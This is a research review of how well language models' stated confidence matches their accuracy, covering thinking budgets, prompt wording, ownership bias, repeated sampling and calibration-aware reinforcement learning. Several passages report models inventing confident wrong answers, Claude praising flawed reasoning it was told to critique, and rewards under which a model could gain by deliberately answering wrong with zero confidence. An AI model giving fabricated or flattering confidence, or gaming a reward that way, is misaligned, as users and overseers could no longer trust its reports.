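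On factual questions, longer thinking can lead a model to give a confident wrong answer instead of declining. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that models attempted more questions when they thought longer, and so invented more answers. In one example, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b considered a few possibilities at low effort and then declined to answer. At higher effort it kept trying to recall the answer, and its chain moved from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", which was wrong. Invented answers also recurred more often as chains got longer. This pattern is a plausible explanation for the SimpleQA result, but one example can't show how common it is.

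Longer thinking improves calibration more on problems where the model can keep finding solutions it missed. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) tested tasks that have several correct solutions. With more reflection, models found more of the solutions and became less overconfident. When the tasks got harder, models with long chains of thought lowered their confidence, while models with short chains stayed highly confident even as they found a smaller share of the solutions.

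### A U-shaped curve?

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, propose that calibration first improves with thinking and then gets worse. Let $B$ be the thinking budget in tokens. They say that a model shows calibration drift if there is a critical budget $B^*$ such that

$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{ECE}(B)}{dB}<0\ \text{ for } B<B^*,\qquad \frac{d\,\mathrm{ECE}(B)}{dB}>0\ \text{ for } B>B^*.$$

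ECE plotted against budget would then be U-shaped, with its lowest point at $B^*$.

They argue that a model settles on a hypothesis in the first few tokens and that the text it generates afterwards tends to support it. A longer chain therefore looks more consistent and leads to higher stated confidence, whether or not the hypothesis was right. The formal argument depends on the assumption that later reasoning never changes whether the answer is correct. That may be roughly true of questions a model misses at every effort level, but it rules out the main way thinking helps, which is by turning wrong answers into right ones.

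The experiment used two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, and didn't include any reasoning-trained models. The 47 questions contained traps, such as a frog that climbs 3 meters up a wall each day and slides back 2 meters each night. The researchers varied the amount of reasoning through the prompt, which asked for no reasoning (none), two or three sentences (light), a step-by-step solution (medium), or several approaches with checks (heavy). They asked for confidence afterwards, as a number from 0 to 1, and ran every question three times. They tested the 70B model only in the "none" condition.

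These are the results for the 8B model. Mean confidence is the sum of the published accuracy and the published gap.

| Budget | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | Published ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 0.954 | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| Light | 0.732 | 0.981 | 0.249 | 0.104 |
| Medium | 0.653 | 0.989 | 0.336 | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 0.739 | 0.984 | 0.245 | 0.015 |

The published ECE rises and then falls as the budget grows, rather than tracing a U. It is lowest at the largest budget, where it should be getting worse according to the theory. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that the curve doesn't match their definition and describe it as partial drift.

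The ECE figures can't be right, because ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. Without reasoning, the gap is 0.493 but the published ECE is 0.044. Either the two columns come from different sets of responses or the calculation contains an error. The gap is the safer measure, and it halved between no reasoning and heavy reasoning.

The researchers could extract both an answer and a stated confidence from only 42% of responses. An unsure model is probably more likely to hedge than to give a number, so the usable responses may lean towards high confidence. The test also had only 47 questions, so the dip in accuracy at the medium budget could easily be chance.

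### When does more thinking help?

More thinking reduces overconfidence only if accuracy rises by more than mean confidence does. The table gives both changes in percentage points. The GPQA figure for confidence is based on the assumption that the models were overconfident in every bin.

| Comparison | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B on trap questions, none to light | +27.1 | +2.7 | −24.4 |
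| Llama-3.1-8B on trap questions, light to heavy | +0.7 | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| o3-mini and Claude on GPQA, low to high | +10.8 | +5.3 | −5.5 |
| o3-mini on questions it always missed, low to high | 0 | +7 | +7 |
| Claude on questions it always missed, low to high | 0 | +2 | +2 |

Mean confidence rose in every row, and overconfidence fell only where the extra thinking corrected answers. For the Llama model, two or three sentences of reasoning brought nearly all the benefit, and the much longer instructions added almost nothing. On SimpleQA, a small gain in accuracy came with a larger rise in ECE, which fits the same pattern. The test with several correct solutions also fits, since more reflection produced more of them.

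The effect of a larger thinking budget therefore depends heavily on the questions. A budget that improves calibration on graduate science may worsen it on obscure facts, and may do less for a stronger model that already solves most of the science questions at low effort. The rule doesn't apply to comparisons of thinking with no thinking, where confidence can also fall towards accuracy without any answers changing.

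### Predicting how confident climate scientists are

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) reaches the most negative conclusion about long thinking, but it measures how well models predict experts' confidence, which is not what the other studies measure. Its data come from the latest reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which many statements carry a label for how much confidence the evidence justifies. For example, a statement that droughts in some region will become longer might be followed by "(medium confidence)". The researchers removed the label and asked models to predict whether it was low, medium, high or very high.

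One study tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 300 statements with thinking budgets from 0 to 24,576 tokens. Accuracy was 41.7% without thinking, peaked at 45.0% with 64 to 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% with 768, and returned to 41.7% with the largest budget. With only 300 statements, the early gain of 3.3 points could easily be chance. The drop from the peak is less likely to be chance, but comparing the highest and lowest results from many budgets exaggerates it.

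The researchers measured overconfidence by numbering the labels from 0 (low) to 3 (very high) and comparing the model's average prediction with the experts' average. The model's average was 6% too high without thinking and 21.3% too high with a budget of 384 tokens. On a second dataset, about the strength of evidence that substances cause cancer, the overestimate rose from 15.6% to 35.6% with a budget of 320 tokens.

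These figures concern the experts' confidence in a claim, not the model's confidence in its own answer. If the experts chose "medium" and the model predicts "high", Lacombe and colleagues count that as overconfidence. But they never asked the model how sure it was of its prediction. It might have said only 40%, which would be sensible for a model that is right about 42% of the time. A model could therefore overrate the certainty of climate science and still accurately estimate how often its predictions are right.

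If a few hundred tokens of thinking make a model rate scientific claims as more certain, they might also make it rate its own answers as more certain. But the steep rise comes at very small budgets (384 tokens is a sixty-fourth of the maximum), so it is weak evidence about the difference between long and very long thinking. Reasoning models as a group also did not do worse than chat models on this task. Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictions were 0.066 too high on the four-label scale, compared with 0.283 for GPT-4o.

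With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 48.7% to 89.3%, and Flash's reached 88.3%. Lacombe and colleagues take this as a sign that access to evidence matters more than thinking. A simpler explanation is that the models found the labels. Every statement in the dataset comes from a public report in which the label appears in parentheses at the end of the same sentence, so a search for the sentence could return the answer. The labeled dataset is also public, and the researchers don't describe filtering either source out of the search results.

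The size of the jump fits this explanation. The researchers trained a small classifier on thousands of the labeled statements, and it reached only 53.7%. They suggest that even climate scientists might not do well on the task. A model that read related evidence would be unlikely to match a committee's choice between "medium" and "high" close to 90% of the time. The result with search therefore probably shows that the models can look up a label, and it shouldn't count as evidence about calibration.

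### One long chain or several attempts?

Extra computation can go into a longer chain, or into answering the same question several times from scratch and comparing the answers. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) at the University of Tartu tested the second approach with gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They used 17 sets of questions in mathematics, other sciences and the humanities.

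For each question, they collected ten attempts and repeatedly drew $K$ of them at random. The final answer was the most common one, with ties broken by chance. They then scored that answer in three ways. Stated confidence, $\mathrm{VC}$, is the average percentage given by the attempts that chose the answer. Agreement, $\mathrm{SC}$, is the share of attempts that chose it. The third score is the average of the two:

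$$\mathrm{SCVC}=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{SC}+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{VC}.$$

These are the AUROCs, averaged over models and question sets:

| Score | Attempts | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
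| Both combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Combining both scores with two attempts separated right answers from wrong ones better than using either score alone with eight attempts. Higher accuracy can't explain the gain from the second attempt, because choosing at random between two conflicting answers gives the same expected accuracy as a single attempt.

If two attempts both answer 17, with 90% and 80% confidence, agreement is 1 and average confidence is 0.85, so the combined score is their average, 0.925. If the second attempt had answered 19, agreement would be 0.5, and the score would be 0.70 for 17 or 0.65 for 19. An answer with this split can outrank a unanimous one only if its stated confidence is more than 50 points higher, which requires the unanimous answer to have confidence below 50%. Models seldom state confidence that low, so the combined score ranks answers mainly by agreement,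 and then by stated confidence among answers with equal agreement.

The gain from a second attempt was 0.129 in mathematics and 0.064 elsewhere. Much of the difference comes from 60 AIME problems, on which the scores are very noisy. On the other two mathematics sets, the average gain was 0.079.

The result also counts against a strong version of the self-sampling view, in which one long chain of thought serves the same purpose as many separate attempts. If one chain already reflected how much a model's answers vary, a second attempt would add little. But stated confidence and agreement between attempts were only weakly correlated at first, and they became more similar as the number of attempts grew.

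Del and colleagues came closest to directly comparing longer chains with more chains when they ran gpt-oss-20b at high and low effort with the same total number of tokens. On mathematics, physics and psychology questions, agreement among many short chains predicted correctness much better than agreement among a few long ones. This is partly because two attempts can only agree or disagree, while eight can split in many ways. Stated confidence remained useful with long chains and improved with more of them. The study didn't test whether one chain of double length does better than two ordinary chains, which is the choice a user would face. The comparison is also imperfect because the model makes different mistakes at high and low effort.

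The study measured only AUROC, so it shows that repeated attempts improve ranking but doesn't show whether they improve calibration. The combined score could be less well calibrated than the stated confidence, because it is higher whenever all the attempts agree, as in the example, where 85% became 92.5%. If a model makes the same mistake every time, a second attempt raises the score of an answer that was already overconfident.

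## How much does the result depend on how confidence is asked for?

How confidence is asked for matters most on factual questions, where it can change which kind of model looks better calibrated. On mathematics, science and logic problems, the prompts researchers have compared changed the size of the reasoning models' lead but did not reverse it.

### Six ways of asking

Most studies use one or more of these formats. The prompts below are invented examples.

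| Format | Example of a prompt | Studies that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "Answer the question, then give your confidence from 0% to 100%." | Zeng and colleagues (main test), Han and colleagues, Mei and colleagues |
| Probability | "Answer, then write the probability that you are right, from 0 to 1." | Tian and colleagues; Zeng and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues as a variant |
| Verbal bins | "Answer, then choose one: unlikely, about even, likely, almost certain." | Yoon and colleagues (main test) |
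| Every option | "Give the probability that each of A, B, C and D is correct." | *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, on its multiple-choice sets |
| Several guesses | "Give your four best guesses and the probability of each." | Tian and colleagues; Yoon and colleagues (four guesses) and Mei and colleagues (five) as a variant |
| Second turn | After the answer: "How likely is it that your answer is correct?" | Zeng and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues as a variant, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues |

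Prompts in the same format can still differ in whether they include a sample confidence figure, which a model might copy or stay close to. The percentage prompts from Zeng and colleagues include a sample reply with 80% confidence, and Mei and colleagues also used 80 in their example. The main prompt from Yoon and colleagues lists all ten bins without singling one out. None of these studies tested whether the sample figure affected the results.

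### Labels and numbers

Yoon and colleagues tried three formats on the same models and questions. The table shows the reasoning models' average lead over their chat counterparts on TriviaQA and NonambigQA, calculated from the published scores. It covers the Qwen2.5, GLM and EXAONE pairs, and excludes Qwen3 because its figures in the main test are probably a copy of another model's.

| Format | Lead in ECE | Lead in AUROC |
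|---|---|---|
| Labels with probability ranges | 0.054 | 0.043 |
| Labels only | 0.026 | 0.039 |
| Plain number from 0 to 1 | −0.001 | 0.100 |

When models are asked for confidence as a plain number, reasoning and standard chat models have the same average ECE, but the reasoning models' lead in AUROC more than doubles. The reasoning model still has the better Brier score in seven of eight comparisons when Qwen3 is included.

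When models gave confidence as a number instead of a label, AUROC rose for all three reasoning models on both datasets. Among the chat models, it rose only for GLM-4 and fell for the other two. Numbers allow finer distinctions, such as between 0.91 and 0.99, which fall in the same bin, and the reasoning models seem to have used them well. Plain numbers made calibration worse, possibly because the list of labels showed models that there were eight levels below "Highly likely".

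The range of the scale also matters. In *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026), six models answered questions from three datasets and rated their confidence on the usual scale from 0 to 100. The three most common values made up 78% to 92% of each model's ratings. A scale from 0 to 20 made confidence a better guide to correctness, as measured with meta-d′. Models still preferred round numbers when the scale had irregular limits.

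Choosing between a percentage and a probability seems to matter less. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) found that a scale of 0 to 100 worked better than 0 to 1 for models grading other models' output. But in the tests by Zeng and colleagues, the choice hardly affected the comparison between reasoning and chat models. On the mathematics, science and logic sets, the distilled models and DeepSeek-R1 had a lower ECE than the chat models, by an average of 0.29 with percentages and 0.27 with probabilities.

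Small changes in wording may have little effect on the ranking of answers. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two ways of asking GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for a confidence score from 0 to 1 on 100 questions. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. But a uniform shift doesn't affect correlation. If the second wording had raised every score by 0.10, the correlation would have been 1, and the expected calibration error could have changed by 0.10.

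Xia and colleagues measured how much confidence varies when the prompt changes but the answer stays the same, and found that most methods of estimating confidence were robust. But a model can get a perfect score on this measure by stating 90% every time.

### Asking o3 to explain its confidence

Han and colleagues changed only one line of their prompt, so that it asked for an explanation of the confidence score as well as the answer. On GSM8K, o3's calibration error fell from 24 to 9 and its mean confidence rose from 84% to 90%. It also largely stopped giving scores between 0 and 50. The calibration errors of o1, o3-mini and o4-mini did not change.

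o3 didn't actually explain its confidence, even when the researchers told it to directly. A written justification therefore can't be what improved the score, although the request may have changed o3's hidden chain of thought.

The researchers report the new prompt's results only for GSM8K, where o3 gets 97% of the questions right, so almost any rise in confidence improves calibration. On Humanity's Last Exam, o3's mean confidence was already about 35 points above its accuracy, so the new prompt would probably make calibration worse if it also removed low confidence scores there. The result shows that o3's stated confidence depends on the prompt's wording, but not that asking for an explanation is generally better.

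### Do reasoning models respond less to prompts?

Mei and colleagues conclude that prompt strategies matter much less for reasoning models than for chat models. They compared a basic request with prompts that asked the model to analyze the question step by step, give a confidence for each step, or make five guesses. Averaged over the four models, accuracy and calibration were about the same with every prompt. The researchers think this is because reasoning models already work step by step, so telling them to do it adds nothing.

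That explanation makes sense for the step-by-step prompts, but the five-guess prompt affected models in opposite ways, which the averages don't show. It improved calibration for o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini, but made Claude less accurate and worse calibrated, and Claude's lead over the other models shrank a lot. The prompt could therefore make a real difference to someone using any one of these models.

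The comparison with chat models is also indirect, because Mei and colleagues didn't test any. Yoon and colleagues tried similar prompts on four non-reasoning models, and the effects were fairly small there too. Asking for four guesses raised ECE in all eight comparisons, by 0.04 on average. Asking for confidence at each of four steps lowered ECE in seven of the eight, with an average drop of 0.02 across all eight. These results don't suggest that chat models are much more sensitive to this kind of prompt.

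The four prompts in the Mei study varied how the model should work, not how it should express its confidence. The study therefore doesn't conflict with the large effect that Yoon and colleagues found when they replaced labels with numbers.

### Rating the answer in a second turn

The self-reflection prompt used by Zeng and colleagues, which asks for confidence in a second turn, produced the largest changes in their tests. Each cell below gives the chat model's ECE, then the reasoning model's.

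| Questions | Chat model / reasoning model | Percentage | Probability | Second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Qwen2.5-32B / R1-Distill-32B | 0.752 / 0.240 | 0.740 / 0.223 | 0.289 / 0.193 |
| SuperGPQA | Qwen2.5-32B / R1-Distill-32B | 0.446 / 0.352 | 0.422 / 0.374 | 0.382 / 0.370 |
| SimpleQA | Qwen2.5-32B / R1-Distill-32B | 0.623 / 0.702 | 0.614 / 0.700 | 0.506 / 0.725 |
| SimpleQA | DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 0.515 / 0.324 | 0.505 / 0.305 | 0.500 / 0.551 |
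| FreshQA | Qwen2.5-32B / Skywork-32B | 0.438 / 0.442 | 0.396 / 0.442 | 0.389 / 0.370 |

The second turn helped the chat models more often than the reasoning models. Compared with the percentage prompt, it lowered ECE in 15 of 18 cases for the chat models (three models on six question sets), but in only 11 of 30 for the five reasoning models. On AIME, it removed most of Qwen2.5-32B's calibration error. If the model still got about 10% of the problems right and was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence must have dropped from about 85% to about 40%.

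Yoon and colleagues found no such benefit when they gave chat models a second turn. Their one-turn prompt already told models to assess their confidence before stating it, while Zeng and colleagues' percentage prompt only asked for a score. The second turn may have helped in Zeng and colleagues' tests because it was the first time the models had to examine their answers.

DeepSeek-R1 got much worse on SimpleQA. One possible reason is that the second turn may have shown R1 its final solution without the chain of thought, and so without any doubts the chain contained. This would fit with Yoon and colleagues' finding that a distilled model became much more overconfident when they removed doubts from its chain. Zeng and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

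### Does any prompt put the chat models ahead?

On the mathematics, science and logic sets in the Zeng tests, the reasoning models had lower ECE than the chat models whichever prompt was used. This held in all 60 comparisons (five pairs of models, four question sets and three prompts). On each set, every reasoning model's ECE with its worst prompt was also lower than the paired chat model's with its best prompt. The closest case was SuperGPQA at 32B, where the distilled model's worst ECE was 0.374 and the chat model's best was 0.382.

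Higher accuracy explains most of the reasoning models' lead on these questions, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. A prompt mainly changes confidence, so a chat model that solves few of the problems would have to state very low confidence to catch up. Only the second turn on AIME came close to that.

On factual questions, where the two kinds of model are often about equally accurate, the prompt can change which kind is better calibrated. When confidence was asked for in a second turn, DeepSeek-V3 was better calibrated than R1 on SimpleQA, but the reasoning model Skywork was better calibrated than Qwen2.5-32B on FreshQA. On NonambigQA, GLM-4 had a lower ECE than GLM-Z1 when confidence was given as plain numbers, but a higher one when it was given as labels. A claim that either kind of model is better calibrated on factual questions therefore has to specify the prompt.

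In the tests by Yoon and colleagues, the ranking of models by AUROC was more stable, although reasoning models scored slightly lower than chat models in a few comparisons. Zeng and colleagues compare only ECE across their three prompts, so it is unclear whether the second turn also made chat models better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

### Models trust answers presented as their own

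When a model is asked for its confidence in a second turn, the answer it judges normally appears in the conversation as its own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that this makes models more confident in the answer. They showed six open models the same questions and answers twice, once with the answer in the assistant's message, as if the model had written it, and once with the answer in the user's message. Each time, they asked how confident the model was that the answer was correct.

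Models stated confidence percentages that were 18 points higher on average when the answer appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's. With verbal labels, from "very low" to "very high", the difference was 27 points. Expected calibration error (ECE) was also worse for answers presented as the model's own, by 0.18 with percentages and 0.26 with labels. The researchers call this an ownership bias. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, should instead have made models more confident in the user's answers.

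The researchers asked about each of the four options in every MMLU question separately, so the model's confidence in the four should add up to 100%. Depending on how they measured confidence, the total averaged 198% to 315% when the answers were presented as the model's own and 135% to 243% when they were presented as the user's. This bias toward the model's own answers also appeared on three other sets of questions. On one of them, GSM8K, the average gap in confidence was 8 to 17 percentage points. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, the gap was 11 points.

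These differences may not be due only to ownership, because the wording and format of the prompts also changed. One prompt asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", and only the first split the exchange into two turns. Most of the answers were also wrong options that the researchers had attributed to the model, so the bias could be larger or smaller for answers a model actually chose.

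The chat format, with its markers for user and assistant, affected calibration less than tuning did. Averaged over the six models, the ECE of stated percentages was 0.39 for the base versions, 0.55 for the tuned versions without the chat format and 0.61 with it. The format made calibration clearly worse for four of the models but better for Llama 3.1 8B.

The open models gave their ratings without a chain of thought, so the study doesn't show whether long reasoning reduces the bias. If it does, some of the reasoning models' advantage over chat models could come from being less biased toward their own answers. Testing both kinds of model with each answer presented as the user's would help settle this.

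### A fresh session that looks for flaws

Mei and colleagues tried a more elaborate way to separate answering from judging, which they call introspective uncertainty quantification. A model first answers a question, gives its confidence and shows its reasoning. The researchers then open a new session with the same model, which has no memory of the first, and give it the question, answer and reasoning as the work of another model. The model evaluates the reasoning and states how confident it is that the answer is right, but it may not change the answer.

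In one example, the question was when Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from Richard Serra. The first session guessed 1961 from the artists' biographies, with 75% confidence. The correct year was 1969. The new session noticed that the reasoning relied on rough biographical guesses and lowered the confidence to 20%.

The researchers wrote three versions of the second prompt. A neutral version asked the model to think about the reasoning, and a critical version told it to identify the flaws. Both included the model's stated confidence from the first session. The strictest version also told the model to identify the flaws but left out the earlier confidence, so the model couldn't just repeat it.

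One study tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on GPQA, StrategyQA and SimpleQA. On average, a neutral prompt raised expected calibration error slightly, and two prompts that asked for flaws lowered it. Calibration improved for R1 and o3-mini, especially on SimpleQA, but worsened for Claude, particularly on StrategyQA and SimpleQA. The share of Claude's answers with a confidence of 90% to 95% nearly doubled.

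For example, on a GPQA chemistry question that all three models got wrong, o3-mini's confidence started at 95% and fell to 75% with the critical prompt and 80% with the strictest one. Claude's confidence started at 90% and rose to 95% with all three prompts. Even when told to identify flaws, Claude praised the reasoning and reported no significant flaws.

The improvement for o3-mini and R1 may just be a general drop in confidence. Asking for flaws suggests that there are some, and a model that lowers every score will look better calibrated on SimpleQA, where all the models are usually wrong. On StrategyQA, where they are usually right, the strictest prompt raised average ECE slightly, as a general drop would. AUROC could help settle this, but Mei and colleagues don't report it.

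Claude's result also shows that removing ownership isn't always enough, since the new session treated the work as another model's. Unlike in the ownership experiment, the session read a full argument for the answer, not just the answer. A fluent argument may persuade a model even when the conclusion is wrong.

### Does hedging in the text match other signs of uncertainty?

Users also judge a model's confidence from its wording, without asking for a number. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether the wording of a chain of thought matches the model's internal confidence. For each step $s$ in the chain, another language model rated how decisive the wording sounded, $D(s)$, from 0 to 1. The researchers compared this with a measure of internal confidence, $C(s)$, and defined the faithfulness of the step as

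$$F(s)=1-|D(s)-C(s)|.$$

Internal confidence was measured in three ways. The first used the probabilities of the tokens in the step. The second combined token probabilities with the model's internal activations and carried over confidence from earlier steps. The third had the model write ten new continuations from the same point and counted how many agreed with the original step.

Across whole chains, decisiveness, or lack of hedging, had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the measure based on token probabilities but only 0.10 with agreement among resampled continuations. A reader therefore can't infer from a lack of hedging that the model would take the same step again.

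Gani and colleagues also compared two chat models with versions fine-tuned on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. These are the results on SuperGPQA, with an overall faithfulness score in the last column:

| Model | Decisiveness | Token-based confidence | Activation-based confidence | Faithfulness (token-based) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 0.804 | 0.739 | 0.841 | 0.797 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | 0.463 | 0.787 | 0.888 | 0.602 |
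| Qwen2.5-7B, chat | 0.959 | 0.909 | 0.911 | 0.854 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | 0.584 | 0.822 | 0.925 | 0.682 |

The reasoning versions sounded much less sure, but their internal confidence changed far less. Gani and colleagues conclude that reasoning training made the models sound more cautious without making that caution faithful. Their correlations support a weak link between wording and internal confidence, but the faithfulness scores are harder to interpret. The researchers divided the token-based measure by 8 and capped the result at 1 to fit a scale from 0 to 1. A different divisor would change the gap between wording and confidence, and so the score.

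A model can also be faithful but poorly calibrated. The Qwen chat model sounded almost certain and its internal confidence was also high, so it counts as faithful. But in the tests by Zeng and colleagues, a chat model twice its size got only 29% of SuperGPQA questions right. If the smaller model did no better, it was extremely overconfident, and the reasoning version's more hesitant wording may have been better calibrated.

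The reasoning models hedge more on harder questions, but not enough. QwQ-32B got 87% of AIME problems right and 11% of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, but its average decisiveness fell only from 0.75 to 0.55. Prompts designed to make chat models hedge more faithfully raised the reasoning models' accuracy but barely changed their average faithfulness scores.

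## Why would training for correct answers change stated confidence?

Training for correct answers changes stated confidence only indirectly, because the reward depends only on whether the answer is right. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually lowers calibration error on the kind of problem a model trains on, but mostly by making the model more accurate. Researchers get much better calibration when they include the stated confidence in the reward. Even then, models tend to keep stating a few high confidence values, and their calibration is worse on unfamiliar questions.

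### Why the effect is indirect

Suppose a model reasons, gives an answer and then states its confidence. Under RLVR, the expected reward is the probability that the answer is right, whatever confidence the model states, because the confidence comes after the answer. Wang and colleagues show that the correctness reward therefore has no effect, on average, on which confidence the model learns to state after a given answer.

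Training for correct answers can still change a model's stated confidence because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the confidence. If training teaches a model to write longer chains of reasoning with more checks, its stated confidence may improve through the slow thinking that Yoon and colleagues describe.

Stated confidence can also drift at random, since a reward for correctness alone doesn't correct it. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on coding problems with three random seeds. With a reward for correctness alone, ECE averaged 0.182 with a standard error of 0.070. With a reward that also covered confidence, the standard error was 0.005.

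### A reward that includes stated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from the correctness reward:

$$R=z-(c-z)^2.$$

Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) gives a model that states 90% confidence a reward of 0.99 if its answer is right and −0.81 if it is wrong.

Averaged over the two possible outcomes, the penalty splits into the same two terms as the Brier score of a group of answers:

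$$p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2=(c-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

Only the first term depends on $c$, and it is zero when $c=p$. The model therefore does best by stating the true probability. If $p=0.6$, the expected penalty is 0.24 at $c=0.6$ and 0.3625 at $c=0.95$.

A model could also avoid the penalty by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence, but RLCR gives it no incentive to do so. With honest confidence, the expected reward is $p-p(1-p)=p^2$, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. Some other rewards don't have this property. The table compares the reward for a deliberately wrong answer with the expected reward for an answer that has a 60% chance of being right and is given with 60% confidence.

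| Reward | Honest answer, 60% confidence | Deliberately wrong answer, 0% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.60 | 0 |
| Brier penalty only | −0.24 | 0 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty (RLCR) | 0.36 | 0 |
| Correctness minus logarithmic penalty | −0.07 | 0 |

The logarithmic penalty is $-\log c$ for a right answer and $-\log(1-c)$ for a wrong one. It also favors honest confidence, but it has no upper limit. Damani and colleagues prove that no fixed reward for correctness is large enough to rule out deliberate mistakes under this penalty.

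### How well does RLCR work?

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They also trained separate models on 15,000 mathematics problems.

| Trained on | Tested on | Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
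|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | | RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| | | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA | six other sets | base | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| | | RLVR | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| | | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | three mathematics sets | base | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| | | RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| | | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
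| Mathematics | five other sets | base | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| | | RLVR | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| | | RLCR | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

On HotpotQA, the RLVR model got 37% of the questions wrong and had an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that stated 100% confidence in every answer would get the same ECE and AUROC. The RLVR model's ECE was lower than the base model's only because it answered more questions correctly. On the six other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, its ECE was higher than the base model's.

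That increase may come from how the researchers asked for confidence. They prompted the base model to analyze its confidence, but for the RLVR model they only added a sentence after the answer saying that thinking time had ended, then had it fill in a number. When they gave the RLVR model the analysis prompt they used for RLCR, its ECE on the six other sets fell to 0.39, about the same as the base model's 0.40. So this experiment doesn't clearly show that RLVR damages calibration on other tasks.

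The prompt explains much less of RLCR's advantage. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE was 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 on the other sets, still far below the RLVR model's.

### Does RLVR improve calibration or damage it?

Zeng and colleagues found that distilled models with further reinforcement learning were usually better calibrated on reasoning tasks. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, report that RLVR makes calibration degenerate. The two studies differ in several ways:

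| | Zeng and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model before reinforcement learning | distilled reasoning models, 14B and 32B | Qwen3-8B with thinking off |
| Training problems | coding or mathematics | mathematics in the main test |
| Length limit | 32,000 tokens in testing | 3,000 tokens in training |
| Test questions | mathematics, science, logic and facts | mathematics in the main test |
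| Confidence | stated | token probabilities for the main claim, with stated confidence also reported |

Ma and colleagues base their main claim on a rise in average confidence from about 0.88 to over 0.98, and a rise in overconfidence from 0.312 to 0.362. Both figures come from token probabilities. Their results for stated confidence look quite different. These are the averages over five mathematics sets, before and after RLVR:

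| Measure of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Overconfidence score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 49.0% → 60.4% | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.312 → 0.362 | 0.796 → 0.749 |
| Stated confidence | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.426 → 0.363 | 0.609 → 0.532 |

ECE and the overconfidence score for stated confidence both improved, and only AUROC got worse. If the model was overconfident throughout, its mean stated confidence rose from about 0.90 to 0.95 while its accuracy rose by 11 points.

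The overconfidence score is also hard to interpret. It should be the part of ECE that comes from overconfident bins, which can't be larger than ECE itself. But after RLVR, the published score for token probabilities is 0.362 and the ECE is 0.248. Perhaps the scoring code averages over only the answers in overconfident bins, rather than all answers. In that case, the score could rise even if fewer answers were overconfident.

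Ma and colleagues also argue that overconfidence follows from the mathematics of RLVR, because the best solution puts all the probability on a single correct reply. But the proof in their appendix shows that any mixture of correct replies gets the same reward. Their argument also concerns the probability of a reply, which can rise without changing the percentage the model states.

Both studies found that RLVR lowers the ECE of stated confidence on mathematics, but their AUROC results differ. On AIME, Zeng and colleagues found that AUROC rose from 0.813 for the 32B distilled model to 0.928 for Skywork, the version with further reinforcement learning. The short replies in the Ma experiment might explain the difference, because they left less room for slow thinking.

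AUROC results from other RLVR experiments also conflict. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) included a distilled Llama model, and Wang and colleagues and Fan and colleagues both used Qwen3-8B. All models in this table were trained on mathematics. The arrows show the change from before to after RLVR.

| Study | Tested on | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Lee | mathematics | 33% → 59% | 0.63 → 0.35 | 0.61 → 0.51 |
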